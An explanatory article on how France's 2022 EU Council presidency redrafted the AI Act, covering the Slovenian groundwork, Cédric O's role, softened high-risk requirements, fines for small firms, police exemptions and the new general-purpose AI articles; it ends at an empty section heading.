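# France's 2022 EU Council presidency and the AI Act

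## What did France take over in January 2022, and who ran the file?

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states negotiate and adopt laws, then had to agree on its wording, and they finished in 2024. Member states take turns chairing the Council for six months each, and France held this rotating presidency from 1 January to 30 June 2022. French officials rewrote most of the Commission's text during that time, but the member states did not settle on a common position until December 2022, under the Czech presidency that followed.

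### The Commission's proposal

The Commission built the Act around risk and wanted to ban a few uses outright. These included "social scoring" by public authorities (rating people on their behaviour and treating low scorers worse), systems that exploit the weaknesses of vulnerable groups, and live biometric identification by police in public places, except for a few permitted purposes.

Most of the Act concerns the next tier down, high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it belongs to a product that EU law already requires an outside body to inspect, or if its use appears in Annex III, which lists areas such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name, must then meet requirements on matters such as data quality, technical documentation and accuracy. Some other systems, such as those that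 claim to recognise emotions, carry a lighter duty to tell people what they are dealing with. The Act would impose no new duties on all remaining systems.

Much therefore depended on two lists. Annex I set out the programming techniques that made software "AI", and the Act did not cover products that used none of them. Annex III set out which uses were sensitive enough to carry the heavy obligations. Governments were bound to argue first about these lists and the definitions in the opening articles.

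### What the chair of the Council can decide

A proposal moves through the Council in stages. National officials first go through it article by article in a working party, in this case the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, or Telecom Working Party. The presidency collects their comments and redrafts the proposal as a compromise text meant to bring the governments closer together. The file then goes to Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU, and then to the ministers. If the text is ready, ministers can adopt a general approach, the agreed position that the Council takes into talks with the Parliament. If it is not, the presidency can give them a progress report, which describes the state of the work without committing anyone to a text.

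France supplied the chair at each of these levels. Maurice (2022), in *The Challenges of the French Presidency of the Council*, a briefing for the Robert Schuman Foundation, described the job as planning and chairing nearly all ministerial meetings, as well as the meetings of experts and ambassadors beneath them. The presidency has a good deal of power over a draft because it chooses which articles come up when, sets the deadlines for comments, decides whose suggestions go into the next version, and judges when to ask ministers for a decision.

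The Council presidency cannot adopt anything alone. Under the EU treaties, a Council position on a law of this kind needs a qualified majority, which means at least 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Only the Commission may propose such a law. France also worked to a programme it shared with the next two countries to hold the presidency, the Czech Republic and Sweden. A "French" compromise text from 2022 is therefore a draft that France prepared as president. French preferences could certainly influence it, but it is not a statement of French national policy or a position of the Council.

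### What Slovenia left behind

By January 2022 the Council had been working on the Act for eight months. Portugal opened the discussion in the spring of 2021, and Slovenia, which chaired in the second half of the year, took the working party through the whole proposal. The main record of that work is Slovenia's progress report to ministers, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Slovenia held eight working-party meetings on the Act between July and mid-November, along with five online workshops and a sixth on policing and justice. Telecoms ministers discussed the Act for half a day by videoconference on 15 October. They backed a single law for all sectors, but they wanted clearer definitions and requirements that engineers could meet, and they worried about paperwork for small firms.

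On 5 October Slovenia asked governments for written comments on the first 29 articles, and 18 member states replied. Slovenia had time to redraft only some of these articles. Its compromise text, presented on 30 November, covered Articles 1 to 7 and Annexes I to III, as France noted in its later progress report, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). Slovenia also added a short article on general-purpose AI. France was left to redraft the other 78 of the proposal's 85 articles, and it inherited the governments' written comments on Articles 8 to 29.

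The seven articles that Slovenia had redrafted were among the most contested. Under its new definition, an AI system receives data or other inputs from machines or people; infers how to reach objectives set by humans, by learning, reasoning or modelling with the techniques in Annex I; and produces content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings. Slovenia intended the second requirement to keep traditional software outside the Act, since a program that merely carries out steps its author wrote down does not infer how to reach a goal.

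It is doubtful that the wording achieved this. In *Proposed EU AI Act*, a commentary on the Slovenian text, Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2022) judged the definition still loose enough to cover almost anything, and they could not see why Slovenia had deleted the word "software". Slovenia reported refining the list in Annex I, but Kazim and colleagues wrote that the list was unchanged.

Slovenia's other large change was to exclude national security from the Act explicitly, citing the treaty rule that national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. The clause therefore arguably restated existing law. Kazim and colleagues still thought it mattered a great deal, because the term is vague and each government would interpret it for itself. The same surveillance system might fall under the Act in one country and outside it in another. They acknowledged that EU laws often carry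 such exemptions, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but noted that these are usually tied to specific situations.

The remaining changes tightened some parts of the text and loosened others. Slovenia extended the ban on social scoring to private companies and the protection of vulnerable groups to people in a weak social or economic position. It added digital infrastructure, environmental protection and insurance to the high-risk list. It loosened the text for the police by dropping crime analytics from that list and adding to the purposes for which they could use live biometric identification. It also exempted systems used solely for research and development.

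The Slovenian minister, Boštjan Koritnik, told colleagues on 3 December that early reactions were encouraging and that the next presidency would have to continue the work. The Council of the European Union's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 3 December 2021* (2021) records that he counted the requirements for high-risk systems among the matters the new text dealt with. That was generous, because Slovenia's own progress report listed those requirements, which begin at Article 8, as unresolved, with the complaint that a demand for data sets "free of errors" was almost impossible to meet. France inherited this problem and others on the list, including the division of duties between companies in a supply chain, the cost of compliance for small firms, and the overlap with other EU laws such as the GDPR.

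### Where the AI Act stood among French priorities

In its programme, *Recovery, Strength and a Sense of Belonging* (2022), the French Presidency of the Council of the European Union promised a growth model that would support European digital companies and have Europe set "its own rules for the digital world". France chiefly had in mind the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which puts competition duties on the largest online platforms, the "gatekeepers", and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which deals with illegal content and the algorithms that spread it. The news service Agence Europe's *French Presidency’s priorities centre around DSA, DMA, and cybersecurity* (2022) names the main priorities in its title. On artificial intelligence, it reported that work would continue and that France had opted for a "human-based approach".

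This order made practical sense because ministers had agreed the Council's positions on both platform laws on 25 November 2021, so France could hope to close a deal with the Parliament on each before its term ended. It reached deals on the DMA on 24 March and the DSA on 23 April. The AI Act was still with the working party. The Parliament was no further along, and its two lead negotiators published their draft report only on 20 April 2022. Even if France had forced a Council position through by June, the Parliament would not have been ready to negotiate for some time.

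Before its first working-party meeting, France seems to have anticipated that telecoms ministers might receive a progress report on the AI Act on 3 June, as they did. The German internet industry association eco reviewed the presidency's programme and calendar in early January. Its *Highlights from the Past Weeks* lists the AI Act entry for the June meeting as "(possibly) general approach / progress report", or an exchange of views.

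Work on the AI Act continued alongside the platform laws, which went through other working parties and so did not take up the same national experts' time. France put the Slovenian text before the Telecom Working Party on 11 January and its own first redraft a week later. The group discussed the Act at eleven meetings up to 17 May, by France's count, compared with nine under the Slovenian presidency.

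Senior decision-makers had many other demands on their time. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and France held a presidential election in April and a parliamentary one in June. *France at the head of the Council* (Maurice, 2022) counts 71 meetings of ambassadors during the French term, against 51 and 53 in the comparable half-years of 2021 and 2020. Maurice's assessment of the presidency's digital record at the end of June dealt with the DMA and the DSA. So while officials gave the AI Act steady attention, it got rather little from anyone with the rank to settle a dispute between governments.

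### Cédric O and the officials

Cédric O (the single letter is his full surname) was the French politician responsible for digital policy. He was secretary of state for the digital transition and electronic communications, a junior post attached mainly to the economy ministry. On 3 December 2021 he chaired a meeting of liberal telecoms ministers and presented the plans for the coming presidency. The ALDE Party (2021), the European liberal party that hosted the meeting, singled out the DSA, the DMA and new cybersecurity rules as the concrete aims. On 25 January 2022 O appeared before the Parliament's internal market committee, where, according to the European Parliament (2022), he again pressed for agreements on the DSA and DMA and also "referred to" the AI Act.

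O's fullest public statement on AI during the presidency came on 10 February 2022, before the Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence in a digital age (AIDA). The European Parliament's *Projet d'ordre du jour* (2022), the committee's draft agenda, allotted an hour to the exchange. AIDA was writing a general report on AI and was not one of the committees in charge of the Act, so the exchange was an occasion to set out a political line rather than to negotiate.

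According to the European Parliament's summary, O said Europe faced a "dilemma of two contradictory challenges": it had to catch up with the United States and China in technology while legislating to answer public fears about that technology. He called the Commission's proposal "balanced" and promised to move it forward in the Council. The VPH Institute's *AIDA Committee meeting* (2022), a note by a medical-modelling association that followed the hearing, agrees on the main points: Europe was falling behind, it should move quickly, and its rules should be harmonised and based on risk.

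A sharper warning appears in only one of the three accounts, in the headline of Agence Europe's report on the hearing, which gives France's aim as preventing the crowding out of European firms' AI systems. The wording is a journalist's paraphrase, though it fits the worry about a technology gap. It could mean that costly rules would drive small European developers out of the market, or that American companies would do so whatever the rules were, and those two fears call for different laws. The headline is fair evidence of French concern for European industry, but it is not enough to support a theory of the French drafts.

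O's views on policing bore more directly on the text. In the same week, according to eco's *Highlights from the Past Week*, he argued that parts of intelligence work and the maintenance of public order were matters of state sovereignty, and complained that facial recognition was hindering a sensible debate about which uses of AI were really risky. His view on intelligence matched the exclusion Slovenia had already written, but including public order went further, because that is largely police work and the Slovenian text had kept the police within the Act.

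In May 2026, O testified under oath about these events before a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. O had by then co-founded the AI company Mistral AI, so the testimony should be treated with some care. According to the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), O claimed to have closed the Brussels negotiations on the DSA and the DMA, but said the conversation on the AI Act had only begun during O's time as minister. The record supports this modest account of O's role. O also called the original proposal very balanced, using much the same word as in 2022.

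O left office before the French presidency ended, though accounts of the period sometimes treat him as the minister who saw the AI Act through it. The Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique's *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022), an opinion by France's ethics authority for public office, gives his last day as 20 May 2022. That was four days after the date on the French progress report and two weeks before ministers met to receive it. The list of participants in the Council of the European Union's *TTE (Telecommunications) Council* (2022) shows Gabriel Attal, the minister for public accounts, representing France at that meeting, held in Luxembourg on 3 June. Attal's title mentioned digital policy only because he was attached to the minister for the economy, finance and "industrial and digital sovereignty".

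The change of minister probably made little difference to the text, because ministers were not writing it. Normally, the secretary of state set out the position in public, while officials wrote the articles and argued over them with 26 other delegations. On 10 February, for example, O spoke to AIDA, and on the same day the Telecom Working Party met to discuss French redrafts. O could call on the economy ministry's departments, including its directorate-general for enterprise, and some of the expertise very likely came from there.

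The Council's progress reports credit the drafting only to "the French Presidency" and name no individuals. Julien Vignon, AI policy lead at the economy ministry, was on a panel about the Act on 25 January, hosted by the European Internet Forum (2022), which organises debates on digital policy in Brussels. The Forum gives only Vignon's job title, so this is not evidence that Vignon drafted the compromise texts or chaired the working party.

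## What did the French drafts change, and what did the June progress report leave open?

Between January and May, French officials sent the Telecom Working Party a series of partial compromise texts that together covered Articles 8 to 85 and Annexes IV to IX of the Act. They began with the requirements for high-risk systems and had reached fines and start dates by 5 May. The articles on the AI Board and market surveillance followed later that month. On 7 April the working party held a joint meeting with justice and home affairs experts to go through everything in the draft that affected the police.

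France's progress report to the Council of the European Union followed on 16 May, and ministers received it on 3 June. On 15 June France combined its drafts in a single text, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), which the working party discussed on 17 June. This text is the best single record of the French drafting, but its first seven articles also contain Slovenia's edits, so some of the changes to the Commission's proposal are Slovenian.

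France described its aim as balancing security and fundamental rights against growth, competitiveness and innovation. For companies, this mostly meant lighter duties.

### Requirements for high-risk systems

The Commission had wanted the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be relevant, representative, "free of errors and complete". Article 10(3) of the June text still requires relevant and representative data, but the data need be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible". According to a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles), providers should consider what is technically feasible and what data are available. The change addressed the complaint about error-free data that Slovenia had recorded. It also made the rule harder to enforce, since an authority would have to show that the provider could have done better.

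France also narrowed the duty to check data for bias. Article 10(2) of the Commission's proposal required providers to examine their data for "possible biases". The June text required them to look only for biases likely to affect health and safety or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law.

Article 9, on risk management, changed in a similar way. The Commission had asked providers to identify the "known and foreseeable risks" of each system. France limited this to the risks most likely to occur given the system's intended purpose, and only to those that the provider could reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. France also acknowledged in the Council of the European Union's progress report that the requirements can conflict. Collecting less personal data protects privacy, for example, but can make a system less accurate or less fair. Providers may therefore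 balance the requirements against each other.

Small firms got further relief. Under Article 11, they could replace the standard technical file with equivalent documentation if the authority approved it. A new Article 55a exempted microenterprises, which under EU rules have fewer than ten staff, from running a quality management system. France had identified this requirement as one of the main costs for microenterprises. They would still have to manage risks, monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents.

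The French drafts made some duties stricter. The Commission had proposed that providers and users keep a system's automatic logs for an "appropriate" period, and France set a minimum of six months unless other law provided otherwise. Users had to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A provider based outside the EU may need a representative inside it, and Article 25 made that representative jointly liable for defective systems. But France made it harder for inspectors to see source code. They could ask for it only after tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents had proved insufficient.

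### Who must assume a provider's duties

Most of the Act's burdens fall on the provider, so it matters who counts as one. The Commission's Article 28 counted anyone as a provider who sold a high-risk system under their own name, changed its intended purpose or substantially modified it. France moved these rules to a new Article 23a and added a case the Commission had missed, in which someone gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk. Suppose a company buys software for sorting customer feedback and resells it for screening job applicants. Under Article 23a, the reseller becomes the provider, since it created the risk.

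A company that puts its own name on an existing high-risk system also becomes the provider, but France allowed the parties to divide the obligations differently by contract. This suits businesses that sell each other's products under their own brands. It could also let a company with more bargaining power shift its obligations onto a weaker one.

France included special rules for general-purpose systems, which can serve many purposes and so fit badly into this scheme.

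### The AI Board and national authorities

The Commission had proposed a European Artificial Intelligence Board, which it would chair, made up of the heads of national supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog. Under Article 57 of the Council of the EU's June text, a member-state representative chairs the board, the Commission attends without a vote, and the Supervisor becomes an observer. Eight "independent experts" join the national representatives, two each for small firms, large companies, universities and civil society.

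Calling these members "independent" overstates their independence, because they would be chosen to represent particular interests and companies would hold half of the seats. The Board itself became more independent of the Commission. It could issue opinions on its own initiative, advise on changes to the lists in Annexes I and III, and request guidelines that the Commission would then have to write under a new Article 58a. However, its powers remained advisory, and enforcement stayed with the member states. France also gave governments more freedom over enforcement by dropping the requirement to name a single national supervisory authority.

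### Fines and deadlines

France set out its changes to the penalties in a text of 3 May, also titled *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (Council of the EU, 2022). The Commission had put breaches of the data quality rule in the same top tier as the banned practices, with fines of up to €30 million or 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. France moved them down a tier, where the maximum was €20 million or 4 per cent. Providers would therefore face a smaller fine for breaking a rule that was also softer.

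France also introduced separate ceilings for small and medium-sized firms, including start-ups, and revised them in June. The percentages in the table refer to worldwide annual turnover.

| Breach | General ceiling for companies (whichever is higher) | Small firms, 3 May | Small firms, 15 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €30 million or 6% | 3% | 3% |
| Most other duties, including data quality | €20 million or 4% | 3% | 2% |
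| Misleading information to authorities | €10 million or 2% | 3% | 1% |

Oddly, the May version set a higher rate for small firms than the general one for misleading information. By June, France had set the small-firm rate at half the general rate in every tier. The maximum fine for a small firm could fall by far more than half, because the fixed sums matter most to small companies. Under the Commission's proposal, a firm with a turnover of €10 million that used a banned practice could have faced a fine of €30 million. If the percentage is the only ceiling for small firms, as the June wording suggests, the maximum falls to €300,000.

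The French drafts changed Article 85 so that the Act would apply 36 months after entering into force instead of 24, and governments would have twelve months instead of three to set up the authorities and inspection bodies. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French Presidency of EU Council specifies amount of fines applicable* reported that several member states had asked for longer deadlines. France argued that governments needed time to prepare and companies time to adapt, and cited the GDPR as an example. The GDPR is a weak precedent because it applied two years after entering into force, the same interval the Commission had proposed for the AI Act. The June text kept the 36 months in square brackets, the usual sign that a point is still provisional.

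### Sandboxes and real-world testing

France twice rewrote Article 53, which covers regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a company develops a new system under an authority's supervision before selling it. The June version was much shorter than the one before, to give governments more flexibility in setting up sandboxes. Participants who followed the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith would not be fined, though they would remain liable for any damage. They could also get written proof of what they had done, which inspectors might later take into account. If the authority agreed, they could test their systems in real-world conditions.

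The new Articles 54a and 54b also allowed providers to test the high-risk systems listed in Annex III in the real world, outside any sandbox. The provider would send a plan to the market surveillance authority and could start if the authority did not object within 30 days. A test could last up to twelve months. Participants had to give informed consent and could withdraw at any time, and it had to be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

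These are substantial safeguards, but the Council of the European Union's progress report describes this kind of testing as "unsupervised". Providers had to register each test in an EU database, but only the authorities and the Commission could see the entry unless the provider agreed to make it public.

The sandbox rules on personal data caused more trouble. Article 54 of the Commission's proposal let sandbox participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, if their system served a substantial public interest in fighting crime, protecting public safety and health, or improving the environment. An earlier French draft went further by creating a new legal basis for collecting personal data. The GDPR requires a legal basis for any use of personal data and limits which legal bases a law can create.

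In June France withdrew the addition. It explained in the Council of the EU's consolidated text that the provision lacked legal certainty and could be challenged in court for not complying with the GDPR. If a challenge had succeeded, a company that had built a system on such data might have had no right to the data. France also added energy, transport, public administration, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure to the areas in which existing data could be reused.

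### Law enforcement

France said it wanted to reflect the particular constraints on the police and give them more flexibility. It began with the definitions, because these determine how far the ban on live biometric identification in public places extends. The June text excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as those that unlock a phone or open a door. France justified this fairly defensible distinction by saying that such systems affect rights far less than those that can scan large numbers of people.

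Other clarifications excluded more situations from the ban. Prisons and border control areas would not count as publicly accessible. If someone refused or was unable to identify themselves during an identity check, the police and the migration and asylum authorities could use biometric systems to identify them without the prior authorisation that the Act otherwise required.

The Commission's proposal already allowed the police to begin live biometric identification in an emergency without approval from a judge or independent authority. The June text required them to request approval without undue delay and to stop at once if it was refused.

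France added Article 47(1a) on conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The Commission's proposal allowed a market surveillance authority to authorise the use of an unassessed system for exceptional reasons. France's draft let the police put such a system into service first and request authorisation during or after its use, if there was an urgent reason of public security or an imminent threat to life. If the authority refused, the police had to stop using the system. However, Article 47(1a) did not require them to discard the results it had already produced, so a suspect could remain under investigation because of a result from a system the authority had refused to authorise.

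France also widened an exception to the transparency rules. Under the Commission's Article 52, people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation (sorting people into groups by physical traits) had to be told about it. The exception for criminal investigations covered only categorisation. France added a new paragraph 2a that extended it to emotion recognition where the law permits it, so a person being questioned would not have to be told. Unlike the exception for categorisation, the new one was not "subject to appropriate safeguards" for other people's rights. Police emotion recognition remained on the high-risk list, so its providers would still have to meet the requirements on accuracy, documentation and oversight.

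Such secrecy can protect an investigation by not alerting the suspect, but it also prevents people from contesting a machine's judgement about their emotions, because they do not know it was made. France also cut what the public could learn from the EU database, where entries on police and migration systems would no longer include the specific context and conditions of use.

The main civil-liberties objection was to the Commission's proposal itself, not just to France's amendments. In a joint opinion of June 2021, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for a general ban on the automated recognition of people in public places. They also called for a ban on emotion recognition, with narrow exceptions such as some medical uses. They already thought the Commission's proposal too permissive,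 and France's drafts moved further from their position. The recitals still contained the argument for a strict ban, that live identification can create "a feeling of constant surveillance" and discourage people from joining demonstrations.

France noted in the Council of the European Union's progress report that some member states wanted stricter prohibitions, while others wanted fewer bans on police systems and fewer of those systems classed as high-risk.

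### The five open issues

France listed that disagreement among five matters that needed more work. The same matter included a request from some governments for a separate law, or at least a separate chapter, for the police, migration and related authorities, though the vast majority preferred a single set of rules. It also included the exclusion of national security, which most governments welcomed, though some still wanted to know exactly what it covered.

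The definition of AI was a more fundamental issue, because some member states still found it ambiguous and too broad to separate AI from traditional software. France had not changed Slovenia's definition, and Annex I of the June text still listed "statistical approaches" and "search and optimization methods", which much ordinary software uses. Governments also worried that the high-risk category could include harmless tools. Under Article 6(3), every system described in Annex III was high-risk, however small its part in a decision, and so faced the full set of obligations.

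Some delegations feared that dividing enforcement among 27 countries would work poorly for products sold online across borders. France agreed that the governance framework might need to be reconsidered, but its drafts had so far given national governments more latitude, which did little to address this concern.

Member states also disagreed about how much the Commission could change later without a new law. It would be able to amend Annexes I and III through delegated acts, which take effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The June text gave the Commission this power for five years at a time, renewed automatically unless either institution opposed it, and required it to review both lists every two years. Some member states wanted tighter limits, which is understandable because adding a line to Annex III could bring a whole industry under the Act's heaviest duties.

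The last issue was overlap with other EU laws, including the GDPR, its counterpart for the police and the general rules on product safety. France said it had made considerable efforts to align the texts but that legal conflicts might remain. It kept working on this after the report, and the Council of the EU's June text has new recitals explaining that the Act leaves existing data protection rights and duties intact. The withdrawn sandbox provision shows that the overlap caused practical problems.

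### The ministers' meeting and the last French text

The Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 3 June 2022* (2022) reports that telecoms ministers backed the proposal's main aims and "took note" of France's report. They did not adopt a general approach or agree on the wording of any article. Little should be read into the expression of support, because the summary uses the same sentence for two other unfinished proposals, on digital identity and access to data. The policy debate at the meeting was about the environmental effects of digital technology.

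France also started a second round of redrafting. In March it asked governments for written comments on Articles 40 to 55a, but by mid-May it planned to revise only the innovation measures, Articles 53 to 55a, before its term ended. Those revisions went into the 136-page consolidated text of 15 June, which delegations received two days before they were due to discuss it.

France asked the working party to "take note" of the text and examine the main changes. On the eve of the meeting, the civil-liberties organisation Statewatch published a notice, *EU*, saying it expected the draft to go to ambassadors and then ministers for approval if the working party agreed. The draft instead went to the Czech presidency for further redrafting.

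## How did France propose to regulate general-purpose AI?

Under the Commission's proposal, a provider's duties depended on its system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specified in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This suits a tool with one job much better than a language model such as GPT-3, made by the American company OpenAI. In 2022 Microsoft was licensing GPT-3 to businesses, which could use it to build a chatbot, summarise reports or write marketing copy. If the provider of such a model named no sensitive use, it had none of the duties for high-risk systems, regardless of how its customers used the model.

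The Commission's proposal did not mention general-purpose AI, which surprised many people, according to Williams's mid-2022 New Statesman article, *Inside Europe's fight for ethical AI*. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) notes that people rarely used the term before work on the Act began. The proposal in effect placed the duties on whichever company put a model to a high-risk use, and legal experts asked how that company could vouch for a model it had bought from someone else and barely controlled.

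Google's proposal, which suited its own interests, was for the Act to separate the providers of general-purpose AI from the "deployers" who put it to use. Providers would only have to give deployers the information they needed to show their own compliance.

### Slovenia's Article 52a

Slovenia's compromise text of November 2021 came close to this. Under its new Article 52a, placing a general-purpose system on the market did not by itself bring that system under the Act, whether or not it was open source. Anyone who sold or used the system under their own name for a purpose the Act covered became the provider. So did anyone who built it into a product with such a purpose, even without modifying it. A recital in the Council's text added that the makers of general-purpose systems "should cooperate, as appropriate" with these providers. But recitals only help to interpret a law and don't create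 duties themselves, so a model's maker could have refused.

The article arguably changed little, since the Commission's text already didn't cover most of these makers. Its main effect was to remove any doubt about this. In *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, a commentary for the Brussels Privacy Hub, Malgieri and Tiani (2021) thought it could bring developers clarity and fewer burdens, but feared a "slippery slope towards protection gaps". A system that could do risky things would stay outside the Act until someone developed it for a risky use, so its designers would have fewer duties when they made the basic choices.

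Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University who wrote a report on the Act for the Ada Lovelace Institute, told Williams more bluntly that Slovenia had dumped the effort and liability on small companies downstream, which probably had neither the legal right nor the practical ability to inspect or fix the model.

### The French text of 13 May

France deleted Article 52a and replaced it with Articles 4a to 4c. Williams attributes the change to a backlash against the Slovenian version. France itself said, in the Council of the EU's text of 13 May, that it wanted a better balance between the providers of general-purpose systems and the providers of high-risk systems that use them. National officials discussed the text in the Telecom Working Party on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*.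 France's progress report to ministers was dated 16 May, so it could not reflect that discussion.

Article 3(1b) defines a general-purpose AI system as one whose provider intends it for "generally applicable functions", such as recognising speech or images, generating audio or video, detecting patterns, answering questions and translating. Such a system can serve many contexts and form part of many other systems. The definition also covers open-source software.

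The French definition is broad. A program that only transcribes speech seems to qualify, because speech recognition is on the list. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* instead separates general-purpose from narrow systems by how many distinct tasks they can complete, which would probably exclude such a program. The French definition also depends on what the provider intends, whereas Slovenia had described systems that "are able to" perform such functions. A provider could therefore argue that a model built for one task was not general-purpose, even if it turned out to be good at many others.

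Under Article 4a, a general-purpose system is subject only to the requirements in Article 4b, the Act's bans and its transparency rules. It must meet the Article 4b requirements even if the provider sells it as a pre-trained model, which has learned from a large body of data but can be fine-tuned (trained further) by customers for their own needs. A provider therefore could not avoid the requirements by arguing that its product was unfinished.

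Article 4b applies to general-purpose systems that "may be used" as high-risk systems or as components of them, which includes almost any capable language model. These systems must meet the rules on risk management (Article 9), data (Article 10), technical documentation (Article 11), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15), in the softened form France had already drafted. They also need most of the user instructions that Article 13 requires, including a description of what the system can and cannot do.

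These articles refer repeatedly to a system's intended purpose, which a general-purpose system lacks. Article 4b(6) solves this by replacing "intended purpose" with any possible high-risk use. This is legally neat but would have been hard to apply. Article 10, for example, requires training data that reflect the particular setting in which a high-risk system will operate. The maker of a recruitment tool knows that setting, but the maker of a language model would have to consider recruitment, policing, critical infrastructure and everything else in Annex III before knowing who its customers would be. The only relief France offered was that providers could take account of the state of the art. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) quotes a later proposal by the Czech presidency that the Commission adapt the requirements to general-purpose systems.

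Article 4b omits two of the main requirements for high-risk systems, automatic record-keeping (Article 12) and human oversight (Article 14). France's note does not explain why. A plausible reason is that both concern a system in operation, and people usually operate the customer's product. France also left out the quality management system and the duty to report serious incidents. Because Article 4a makes the list in Article 4b exhaustive, all four omissions are exemptions.

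The provider still has to register the system, correct it if it breaks the rules, monitor it after sale and keep its technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years. It also has to affix the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. To earn the marking, the provider assesses itself through a procedure called internal control, with no outside body involved. It checks its documentation against the requirements, then checks that its design process and monitoring match the documentation.

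Article 4b(5) requires the provider to cooperate with companies that want to use its system in a high-risk product and to give them the information they need to comply. This turned Slovenia's recital into a binding duty. But the cooperation must "preserve, as appropriate" intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets.

### Two ways out

Article 4c exempts a provider from all of Article 4b if the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in the instructions or other information accompanying the system. The exclusion must be in good faith, and it is not valid if the provider has "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". A provider that detects or learns of "statistically significant trends of market misuse" must take all necessary measures to prevent further misuse.

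The good-faith condition in Article 4c is strict as written, because anyone who sells a capable language model to the public has some reason to expect misuse. But the article gives providers no reason to look for misuse. The duty to monitor a system after sale comes from Article 4b, so an exempt provider does not have it and needs to act only on misuse that it notices or that someone reports. It is also unclear whether the Article 4b duties would return once misuse became common.

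The exemption has a commercial drawback. Discussing a similar exemption in the final Act, *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) points out that a provider makes its product less useful, and so less attractive, by ruling out high-risk uses. That would matter to a company hoping to sell to banks or police forces, but hardly to one whose customers write advertisements.

The second exemption, in Article 55a(3), depends only on size and frees micro, small and medium-sized enterprises from Article 4b altogether. EU law limits this group to companies with at most 249 staff and also caps their turnover and assets. The exemption is much more generous than the relief France gave small providers of high-risk systems. It also fits poorly with the rest of the scheme, because a company's headcount has little to do with how many products depend on its model.

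France carried these articles into the consolidated text of 15 June with few changes and kept both exemptions as they were. It added a sentence to the recital explaining that general-purpose systems may be high-risk systems themselves or components of other high-risk systems. It also adjusted the definition of the CE marking to cover Article 4b.

In May, the instructions that came with a general-purpose system had to describe its human oversight measures, including any technical aids for interpreting its output. The June version of Article 4b omits this requirement, which comes from Article 13(3)(d). This is consistent, since Article 14 did not require the provider to build such measures, but it left customers with less information. The Council of the EU's note does not list the edit among the main changes and describes the adjustments to the consolidated parts as minor and technical.

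### An example: a tool for screening CVs

Suppose a company makes a language model and licenses it to a software firm. The firm fine-tunes the model to rank job applicants by their CVs and sells the result to employers under its own name. The tool is high-risk because the Commission's Annex III covers systems for recruitment, including "screening or filtering applications" (quoted in *The EU proposed regulation on AI a threat to labour protection*, Global Workplace Law & Policy, 2021).

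In all three texts, the software firm is the tool's provider and must meet all the high-risk duties. The employer, as the user, must follow the instructions and oversee the tool. The position of the model's maker differs between the texts, which changes the help that the software firm can demand.

| Text | What the model's maker owes | What the software firm can demand from the maker |
|---|---|---|
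| Commission | No high-risk duties, unless it markets the model for recruitment | Whatever the contract provides |
| Slovenia | No high-risk duties | Whatever the contract provides; a recital encourages cooperation |
| France | The duties in Article 4b | The information it needs to comply, subject to trade secrets |
| France, if the maker excludes all high-risk uses in good faith | Action against trends of misuse | Nothing under Article 4b |
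| France, if the maker is a small or medium-sized firm | No duties under Article 4b | Whatever the contract provides |

Suppose the tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men. Article 10 requires the software firm to examine its training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. The firm can examine the CVs it used for fine-tuning, but the bias may come from the much larger body of text the maker trained the model on, and the firm has never seen that text. Under the Slovenian text, the firm could test the tool's rankings and ask the maker for help. Under the French text, the maker must examine its data for such biases before it sells the model and tell the firm what it needs to know.

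Article 4c exempts a maker from Article 4b only if the maker excludes "any high-risk uses". *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023), describing the Council's later version of the rule, takes this to mean all of them. A maker whose licence forbids recruitment uses but allows, say, policing therefore stays under Article 4b.

If the licence forbids every high-risk use, the maker's exemption depends on what it knows about its customers. A maker that negotiated the licence with a firm specialising in recruitment software could hardly claim good faith, but one that sells access online to thousands of customers might not know what this firm is building. The exemption therefore favours makers that know least about their customers, which is a strange incentive for a safety law. The software firm would be breaking its licence and would still have to meet every high-risk requirement, with no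 right to information from the maker.

If the maker is a small firm, it has no obligations under Article 4b, even if it knows exactly what its customer is doing. The software firm has no such exemption. With twelve employees, it might still have to answer for a model made by a firm of two hundred that has no obligation to explain it. This dependence on suppliers continued after the French drafts, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) urges model providers to state clearly whether, and on what conditions, their models suit high-risk uses.

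### How critics received it

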